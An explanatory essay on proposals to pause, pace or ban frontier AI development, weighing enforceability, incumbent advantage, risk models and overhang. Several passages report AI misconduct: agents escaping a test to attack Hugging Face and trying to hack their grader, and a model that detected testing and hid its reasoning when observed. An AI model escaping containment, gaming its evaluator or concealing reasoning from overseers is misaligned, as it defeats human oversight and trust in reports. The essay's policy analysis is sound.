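# Can a pause or ban on AI development work, and would it entrench those already in power?

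## What are people asking for when they call for a pause or a ban on AI?

People who call for a pause or a ban on AI want companies to stop some part of the work that makes AI systems more capable, either for a time or until someone can show that it is safe. A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt on a defined activity, usually training models more capable than the best that already exist. A ban, or prohibition, has no set end, or ends only when a stated condition is met. Pacing, a term that spread in 2026, means rules that limit the speed of progress without stopping it. Most of the proposals would apply to the next models and leave alone the AI that people already use.

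### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Developers train it rather than code its behaviour by hand. Training is an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stresses as a safety concern that engineers cannot reliably work out a model's reasons from its weights and cannot give it a goal by editing them. The longest and most expensive stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns its basic abilities from a body of data, as UA.News explains in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

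Inference means running a finished model to get answers. Both training and inference need compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculations that run on them. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training at that scale needs thousands of expensive chips, which is why many proposals start with the hardware.

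Capability can also spread after training. Some developers release open weights, which means they publish the numbers that make up a model so that anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter it. Developers can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to pass on some of its ability cheaply. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) says the American company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that actors with links to Alibaba had used 151 million interactions with its model, Claude, to try to copy its abilities into Alibaba's Qwen. The accusation comes from a competitor, but it gives an idea of the scale.

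The main fear behind the proposals is loss of control. In its milder form, an AI system acts outside the limits its developers set and they fail to notice or stop it in time. This happened in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes agents that went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The economic damage was small. Scher and colleagues fear a much worse form, in which systems become capable enough to disempower humanity permanently, which they think would plausibly end in extinction. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome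 if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and sees the danger in the people who own the software.

### The calls since 2023

The first call to draw wide attention was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose it if the labs did not act quickly. They said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. Fortune (2023) pointed out that month that they did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

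On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement with a larger demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The first signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The institute counted almost 65,000 signatures within the month and has since counted about 134,000.

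Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since the prohibition would end once its conditions were met. But the statement doesn't say who would decide whether developers had met them, and until someone decided that they had, the prohibition would work as a ban.

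In July 2026 employees of the AI companies made their own request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures in an early count, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. The signatories were a small but senior minority of the workforce. Mowshowitz's commentary from the day after the release, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives a total of 1,224 and reprints a tally by company: 546 at Anthropic (about 10% of the staff listed on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and its lab DeepMind (1.9%).

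The signatories were worried about automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building its successors. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but left open when those tools should be used. Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrongly described the statement as a call to slow down now. Mowshowitz observes that someone who thought a slowdown premature could sign it with a clear conscience.

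American politicians went further. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and asked them to pause voluntarily, as their companies had once promised to do if the dangers grew. On 3 September his Senate office set out a bill he had prepared with Representative Greg Casar of Texas (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules, and punish individual offenders with up to 20 years in prison. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

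Nine days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay in which he described the Hugging Face attack. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense. Now he argued that the industry must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but he added that pacing does not mean halting training. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

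On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, outlining legislation. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Hours later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*). Casar responded to Amodei that Congress should ban any AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). In late November the statistician Will Fithian had already called for an immediate stop to training new frontier models, followed by negotiations with China to make the halt international.

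American news reports also use "AI moratorium" to mean a proposed pause on state AI laws, which would not have paused AI development. In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a clause to President Trump's tax bill to block US states from regulating AI for ten years. CNA covers Amodei's opposition to the proposal in *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

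### What the proposals would restrict, and on whose authority

The most direct proposals restrict training runs. The 2023 signatories set their limit at GPT-4, which is easy to understand but hard to apply because inspectors can't directly measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4". Scher and colleagues use FLOP instead. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, and DeepSeek-R1 already exceeds it by a factor of four. They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. Because better methods can make a model more capable without a larger run, the treaty would also restrict some research into those methods.

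A ban on superintelligence restricts a capability, regardless of how much compute is used to reach it. This targets what people fear, but it depends on how superintelligence is defined, and the definitions differ. Scher and colleagues mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while the institute's wording requires only most of them. Sanders and Casar would cover systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow a government, and also systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting a shutdown command. Including those abilities makes the ban much broader, since a model well short of superintelligence might resist being switched off. The limits that Altman and Brockman propose also restrict capability, though they would change as safety methods improve.

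Amodei's approach would let developers keep building stronger models, but only as fast as their safety work allows. One of his suggestions is that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next.

Licensing restricts who may build AI. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, asked every country to make AI companies guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it. A company that could not give the guarantee would not be allowed to build the system.

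Other proposals would restrict data centres and chips. In March 2026, Bernie Sanders's Senate office announced a bill for a federal moratorium on AI data centres, the buildings that house the chips (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The draft treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect small firms and university departments as well as large companies.

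Companies could adopt any of these restrictions voluntarily, or a national law or treaty could impose them. Sanders appealed to the companies in a letter in August and to Congress in a bill a few weeks later. Amodei wants a law. Altman and Brockman want common standards among developers, but Diario TI, in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, notes that they give governments no specific role and do not say who would check compliance. Scher and colleagues want an agreement led by the United States and China, with inspectors and mandatory chip tracking.

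These proposals would affect the same training run differently. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November 2026. A pause like the one proposed in 2023 would have forbidden the run whatever precautions the company took, as would the treaty's FLOP limit. A ban on superintelligence would have allowed it unless the resulting model would count as superintelligent, which regulators would have had to guess in advance from earlier models. Under a speed limit, permission would have depended on how recently Anthropic finished its previous model and whether its safeguards had kept up. A licensing authority would have assessed Anthropic itself, and might well have let it begin while turning away a newcomer with the same plan. A moratorium on new data centres would have changed nothing that month if the company already had enough chips.

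Who imposes a pause matters just as much. Anthropic postponed the run to January by its own choice, which didn't bind its rivals. An American law could have held back OpenAI and Google too, but not Alibaba. A treaty could have bound all four companies if China had signed it and each side had been able to check the other's compliance.

### Two objections

Arguments about a halt tend to mix three questions: whether anyone can enforce it, whether it would make AI safer, and who would gain from it. Critics' two most common objections are about enforcement and who would gain.

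Some critics argue that a ban cannot be enforced. Mindplex, in *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), dismissed the October statement as an "ultimately futile" attempt to stop technological progress. The objection is stronger when it doesn't assume that progress is inevitable. Advanced AI promises wealth and military power to whoever has it, so every capable company and state has a reason to cheat. Cheating may also be hard to detect. As The New Indian Express points out, a data centre that trains its own successor looks the same from outside as one that answers questions about recipes. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so a compute limit that catches every dangerous training run today will miss some later, and nobody can recall model weights that are already public. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate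 that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They give a US–Chinese agreement without worldwide enforcement perhaps a couple of years. If all this is right, a ban would leave the same technology to be built by less careful developers.

Critics also object that a halt would freeze the existing order. The company with the best model could go on selling it, while no challenger could train a better one. Licences favour firms that can afford lawyers and auditors, and regulators who need technical advice will get much of it from those same firms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow everyone down. There is a similar complaint between countries. China's *Global Times*, which Alberto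 quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", and he does want the United States to go on denying China advanced chips while American companies slow down. Even a rule that stopped start-ups and universities but missed a state's secret programme would shield the leading companies from competition at home. A rule written out of sincere concern for safety would protect them just as effectively as one written in bad faith.

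## What would a pause buy, and would the gain last once it ended?

A pause that everyone obeyed and that favoured nobody could still be a mistake if it made AI no safer or only postponed the danger. People who want a pause argue for it on the grounds that AI's capability is growing faster than the ability to control it, that some failures are permanent, and that each developer bears only part of the risk it creates.

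### The case for stopping

Some of the evidence that AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety comes from the developers. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes that no lab has solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra recognized about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

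The case for a pause depends heavily on the premise that some failures would be permanent. Engineers normally learn from accidents, and when a company can repair a fault, it is usually cheaper to release the product and fix what breaks. That approach fails if the accident is a lasting loss of control over the system. Someone who expects only repairable harm from AI has much less reason to want a pause.

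A company that releases a dangerous system keeps the revenue, while everyone bears the risk of a catastrophe. If it holds back, it loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argued in March 2026 that safety work takes time, and that if developers don't have enough of it at some stage, the next generation of AI could destroy humanity. Opponents of restraint who admit that such scenarios are realistic, he said, are in effect planning to die in them. He wants governments to "build the brakes", meaning the ability to slow down if the evidence calls for it, and he thinks a wise and well-coordinated civilisation would use them for several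 years. He doubts that one long pause is the right approach and would prefer a check at each new level of capability, with a real possibility of passing it.

All of this takes for granted that extra time produces extra safety, and that the waiting isn't itself too dangerous.

### What a year's pause does in a model of the risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to separate the two. The paper follows an AI company from the day its models can do all its software engineering to the day they beat top human experts at virtually everything. Throughout, the company faces a hazard, the chance per month of irreversibly losing control, given that it hasn't happened yet.

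Part of this is state hazard, the danger of operating a model of a given capability, which mounts up with every month the model runs. The rest is step hazard, the danger of building a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Step hazard depends on how far capability rises, however long the rise takes. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. The monthly hazard is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

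where h is the state hazard, k the step hazard per unit of capability gained, v the speed at which capability grows, and S the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. If H is the hazard summed over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). During a pause v is zero, so step hazard stops. State hazard continues, and S has time to grow.

Most of the numbers are assumptions. Gan assumes that at full speed the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan also cites, give median estimates of 5 to 10% for the chance of catastrophe. Gan further assumes that compute doubles every six months regardless of the rules, that state and step hazard contribute equally at full speed, and that the danger rises steeply with capability,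 with three quarters of it falling in the last three months.

A 12-month pause at the very start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if safety research achieved nothing during it. The early model is fairly harmless, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so a year of waiting adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard. Meanwhile the company's compute quadruples. When development resumes, the company passes through the later levels faster than it would have without the pause and spends less time operating each dangerous model, which cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.201. A later pause adds more hazard because the company waits with a more dangerous model, while the reduction hardly changes, so a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk.

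This is an odd argument for a pause because nobody learns anything during the pause, and the whole benefit comes from the rush afterwards, which many people regard as the main danger of pausing. The argument assumes that a company can take its steps in quick succession without making them riskier. Gan accepts that the rush could add risk instead if hazard rose more than in proportion to speed. Without the growth in compute there would be no rush, and a pause that taught nobody anything would only add the 0.0282. A different guess about how danger rises with capability would change the month-12.8 threshold, but a lower estimate of the overall risk would not, because it would shrink both the risk that the pause adds and the risk that it removes.

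The big gains in the model come from learning. If the company spends the same 12 months using its research compute for safety, and then develops at its old pace, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. But this result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody measured. Gan assumes that a month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan chose that figure so that a one-year pause would match another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that a system of government risk limits would bring the probability down to 40%. So the model can't show whether a pause works, only what would follow if the forecasters were right about safety research, and how much depends on that. For example, a regulator might promise to keep the hazard below about 5% a month and to delay no advance by more than a year. Gan calculates that no rule can guarantee both unless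 safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

### Pause to do what?

Critics of a pause doubt that the time would be productive. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this objection by asking what a pause would be used for.

One argument against a pause, dating from 2023 when GPT-4 was the strongest model, is that it would hold back alignment research. Alignment researchers make progress by trying their methods on real systems and seeing what goes wrong, and a pause would leave them testing ideas on models they already know how to manage. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory and toy problems, and critics say little of that work proved useful for later models. The methods that did help, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also made the models more capable. If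 alignment and capabilities research are so hard to separate, stopping capabilities research may also stop work on alignment.

The history suggests that alignment research needs capable models, but a pause on new training runs would leave existing models available, and those of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4. Researchers could study problems like Astra's behaviour under testing for some time without a successor. The objection gets stronger the longer a pause lasts, because researchers will eventually have learned most of what they can from existing models. Nobody knows whether that would take one year or ten.

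Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much it matters. If better AI models make safety research three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time for a one-year safety pause is still the beginning, because early findings reduce risk for the rest of the period. Waiting is better only if half of what researchers learn also goes out of date as capability rises. The best starting point then moves to month 9.2, and the remaining risk is 27% instead of 30%. That is a small gain for nine months of further development, though a steeper rise in productivity would increase it.

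Carlsmith lists possible uses for the time a pause would buy. He prefers alignment research done largely by AI, because human researchers are few and slow. Those AI researchers would need a lot of compute, so a pause that switched off the data centres would prevent that research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who favour a global ban, would use the time to make people more intelligent and leave alignment to them. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains. Copying human brains into software might be quicker to use once it worked, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Governments could also use the time to prepare for unemployment and other disruption, or to strengthen the pause.

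His answer raises a practical difficulty. Gan notes that inspectors would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research than to tell training from inference. Allowing the safety research that justifies a pause therefore also leaves room for capability research that the pause is supposed to stop.

### The cost of waiting

If superintelligence would save lives, even a productive pause would lead to more deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal without treatment. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a two-year pause would result in about 124 million preventable deaths. The true figure would be lower, because treatments take time to test and distribute, but it could still be very large.

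Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He gives them an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, assuming medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would drop to 33%.

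This first calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety work reduce the risk over time and asks how long to wait. The answer is to wait as long as each year of delay removes more risk from the launch than it adds in ordinary deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results for the basic version, where the percentages on the left are the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year:

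| Safety progress per year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch is mostly better if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves so little, and a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast. The longest delays make sense when the pace is somewhere in between. The best delay is generally longer for people who care less about the distant future, and shorter for people who expect life after superintelligence to be much better.

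The results depend heavily on the assumed death rate. An average of 40 remaining years of life implies a 2.5% annual risk of death, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies nearly the same rate. Using 0.75% in Bostrom's equation lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years when the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. That rate is too low for long delays, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is more accurate than 2.5% for a pause of a few years.

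Counting future generations changes the calculation further, because for them the main danger of delay is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith puts the chance of this at about 0.1% a year. He concludes that, whether or not future generations are counted, a pause is worth continuing if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He expects a pause to achieve this easily for a few years but not necessarily for decades, so he criticises campaigners who want something close to proof of safety before development resumes.

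A critic on the forum LessWrong said that the calculations in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assume away almost every moral and practical problem, and predicted that people would cite them in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom appears to have replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse this way of counting, but that it might form part of a more plausible view.

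### Pausing now or pausing later

Bostrom's paper also conflicts with most of the proposals on when to pause. Bostrom favors developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across the board) quickly and then pausing before launch, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to speed up sharply once researchers have AGI to work with. In one version of the model, safety progress runs at 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% for a year, then much more slowly. If AGI is available now and the initial risk is 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If AGI is ten years away and developers can hurry, they should hurry, then pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch 8.7 years ahead of the original schedule.

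The advice assumes that a finished but unreleased AGI is fairly safe to keep, because in his basic model the AI catastrophe can only happen at launch. In Gan's model, every month spent operating a powerful system adds to the danger, so late pauses do badly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer had escaped from a test, which supports Gan's assumption. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worries about a late pause for another reason. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he thinks that if companies built very powerful AI and then delayed its release, there is a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. Christiano wants to stop improving the algorithms of frontier AI now, until security and alignment are ready. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing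 ASAP*, argues that stopping at human-level AI would be harder than stopping sooner.

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and leave people less willing to hold another. People whose warnings are ignored may lose credibility if no disaster follows. Badly written rules could replace real safety work with box-ticking. Research might move underground, to less careful countries, or into the military under a national security exemption. Rivals may compete harder once a pause has shown how important the technology is, or accuse each other of cheating. The campaign for a pause could produce extremists, or provoke the industry into sidelining its safety researchers. Bostrom also mentions recession, longer exposure to dangers that better AI could have reduced, and a system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.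 Finally, the pause might become permanent or end in a sudden burst of progress.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these. Some apply more to bad pauses than to pauses in general, and a few can't happen together.

### The burst of progress afterwards

An overhang consists of resources for AI progress, such as chips and better methods, that build up unused during a pause. Gan cites research finding that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If companies' stocks of chips kept growing at that rate, they would double four times during a 24-month pause, giving companies 16 times as much compute. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so work would resume at four times its old speed. Any better methods found during the pause would increase that speed further. Researchers and governments would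 then have less time to respond to each new model than if there had been no pause.

Sixteen is probably too high. Much of the six-month doubling comes from companies spending more on each training run, and they would have less reason to do so if such runs were illegal. The performance per dollar of graphics chips grew more slowly, doubling about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, companies could buy about 1.7 times as much compute for the same money after a two-year pause.

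Overhangs are also hard to find in the history of other technologies. In 2023, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technical progress, looking for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back towards the trend. It found one near match, the land speed record. Record-breaking stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963 and two years of very fast progress followed, though speeds did not quite return to the old trend. Fibre-optic cables show the expected pattern more clearly, but technical difficulties caused their pause.

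AI Impacts suggests some reasons why the pattern is so rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. Investors and talented people leave a field when its future looks doubtful. And if the restricted technology accounts for much of the demand for its key input, progress in that input slows too. The last reason is the important one for AI, which accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips, but whether it applies depends on what the pause covers. A ban on nearly all AI work would shrink the market for chips, but under a pause on frontier training alone, companies would keep buying them to serve existing customers and could switch many of them to training as soon as the pause ended. The search provides little evidence about that case, because few of the technologies in it had an input that kept growing at full speed for another use.

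Governments could try to stop the stockpile of chips from forming. A moratorium on data centres like the one Sanders proposed in March would limit it directly, but would also limit the AI that people already use. Governments could also let the chips accumulate and control how fast developers can apply them to training. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes raising the legal limit on training compute in a series of steps. If companies emerged from a two-year pause with 16 times as much compute, their stock kept doubling every six months, and the limit doubled every three, they would need another two years to bring the whole stock into use. Gan similarly argues that after a one-year pause, a company could return to its old rate of progress with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety or for customers.

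Either way, some of the rules would have to stay in force after the pause. Without them, the safety knowledge would last, but companies would again be free to advance AI faster than they learned how to make it safe.

### Deciding when to lift it

Finke examined the provisions for ending earlier treaties, including agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, the ozone layer and the climate. None of the treaties includes a condition for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. The provisions mostly cover countries that want to leave early. This would be a serious gap in an AI treaty, since most people who want a pause also want the benefits of AI eventually.

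Finke judges possible conditions for ending a pause by whether they track the level of risk, how much freedom they leave each country, how easily everyone can agree that they have been met, and whether they have worked before. The simplest is a fixed date followed by a vote on renewal. Nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived, but its arrival wouldn't show that AI had become safer, and developers who expected the pause to lapse would use the time to prepare to race. A panel of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might dislike its verdict or disagree with it about which risks matter. The panel could instead set a list of technical problems for researchers to solve, much as mathematicians have done with prizes for unsolved problems. It would be easier to check whether those problems had been solved, but the condition would work only if the list contained the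 right ones.

The recommended agreement is a compromise. It would run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation, set up at the start, would work out the conditions for resuming development. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long it took to build the fastest-built frontier data centre. Governments could begin a pause before agreeing on how to end it, but they would sign without knowing what they would have to show in order to resume.

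Someone has to certify that a developer has met the conditions for ending a pause, whatever they are. Carlsmith thinks a regulator within one country could inspect a company's secrets and keep them from its competitors, as regulators do in other industries. He sees no obvious equivalent between rival powers. An American company might have to show its most valuable methods to a body that includes Chinese inspectors, and the US government would expect the Chinese government to obtain them. A country in the lead could therefore find it easier to agree to a pause than to the inspections needed to end one.

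## Why do some argue that no prohibition can stop a technology?

A pause achieves nothing if developers ignore it, and many people believe they would. Writers on superhuman AI and on nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) developed this argument between the 1980s and the early 2000s.

### The argument in its own texts

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, made an early version of this argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected nanotechnology and advanced AI to bring unprecedented dangers, so he considered several ways to stop both technologies. He argued that if individual researchers refused to do the work, others would do it, and that a country that outlawed the research would give the lead to another power, perhaps a more repressive one, since popular movements win only where the people hold power.

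A verifiable worldwide ban looked more promising to Drexler, but he doubted that anyone could define or police it. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and fairly large facilities, whereas ordinary computing leads to AI in small, useful steps with no natural place to stop. Software is also intangible, so nobody could be sure that a laboratory, or in the long run "some hacker in a basement", wasn't close to a breakthrough. The remaining option was force, which would require one power to conquer its nuclear-armed rivals, give up the technology too, and monitor the world indefinitely. Drexler concluded that all these strategies would fail, but in the same passage he called for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to hold off threats until people were ready for them.

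In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that if superhuman intelligence is possible, it will happen, even if every government understands the threat and is terrified of it. He wrote that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He allowed only technical exceptions, such as machine minds proving impossible or hardware ceasing to improve. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that competition was new to Vinge's argument. Ten years earlier he had argued from the acceleration of technology. The addition matters because acceleration alone doesn't explain why a law would fail.

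Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, shared these fears but drew the opposite conclusion in an essay for Wired (2000). He proposed "relinquishment", or limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He conceded much of what sceptics say about enforcement, including that companies were developing these technologies for profit and that ideas, unlike uranium, "can be freely copied", but he saw this as a reason to act early. He thought verification would be difficult but possible, with a regime like the one for biological weapons on a much larger scale. The biological weapons treaty is an awkward model because it has no inspectors.

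The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had helped to alert Joy to the dangers, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as a single project, because many separate projects with different goals are moving towards it as technology of every kind gets smaller. He warned that a broad ban would push the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people, such as terrorists. In his 2003 testimony to Congress he went further, saying that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up essentially all technology, which would require a totalitarian state. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, adds that governments failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. *Open the Future*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), describes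 a different underground, made up of secretive government agencies and global corporations as well as political movements.

But Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He said that he and Joy disagreed about how broad a ban could sensibly be. His objection therefore applies strongly to a general ban on AI but less to a limit on the largest training runs, which would leave most of the field unrestricted.

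### What has to be true

The full argument requires five premises: the technology gives a large advantage, several groups can develop it, the knowledge spreads and nobody can take it back, the cost falls, and one defector can defeat the ban.

AI clearly gives an advantage today, and developers can profit from each improvement along the way. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), observes that some technologies states gave up had long development paths with nothing profitable along them. AI fits the premise better than those technologies did in this respect. The advantage is less certain for the systems that people most want to ban, because a system its makers can't control may be worth nothing to them.

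Katja Grace of AI Impacts illustrates this with a simple game in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Two players, each with ten units of wealth, decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. If either builds, there is also some chance that both lose everything. If that chance is 50%, each player does best by copying the other, so neither has a reason to start. The same payoffs imply that a lone builder comes out ahead on average only if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and that above 90%, building is a mistake even when the other player builds.

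Surveys of AI researchers suggest a 5 to 10% chance of destruction, and at those odds both players would build. But in the game, destruction is no worse than losing to a rival. If it were ten times worse, the threshold above which players would hold back would drop from 45% to about 8%. Vinge's terrified governments would race only if they thought the danger was small or were sure that someone else was already building. Fisher and Severini note that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first, which makes the prediction partly self-fulfilling.

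Simultaneous inventions are evidence that several groups can usually make a discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas thought such cases showed that inventions depend heavily on existing knowledge and little on any particular genius.

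Their list is good evidence that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention, but weaker evidence that stopping all of them would fail, since few of these people faced a law against their work. The list also includes only things that somebody invented, and some inventions came very late. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, one of the delays that Maas mentions. Grace's example is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

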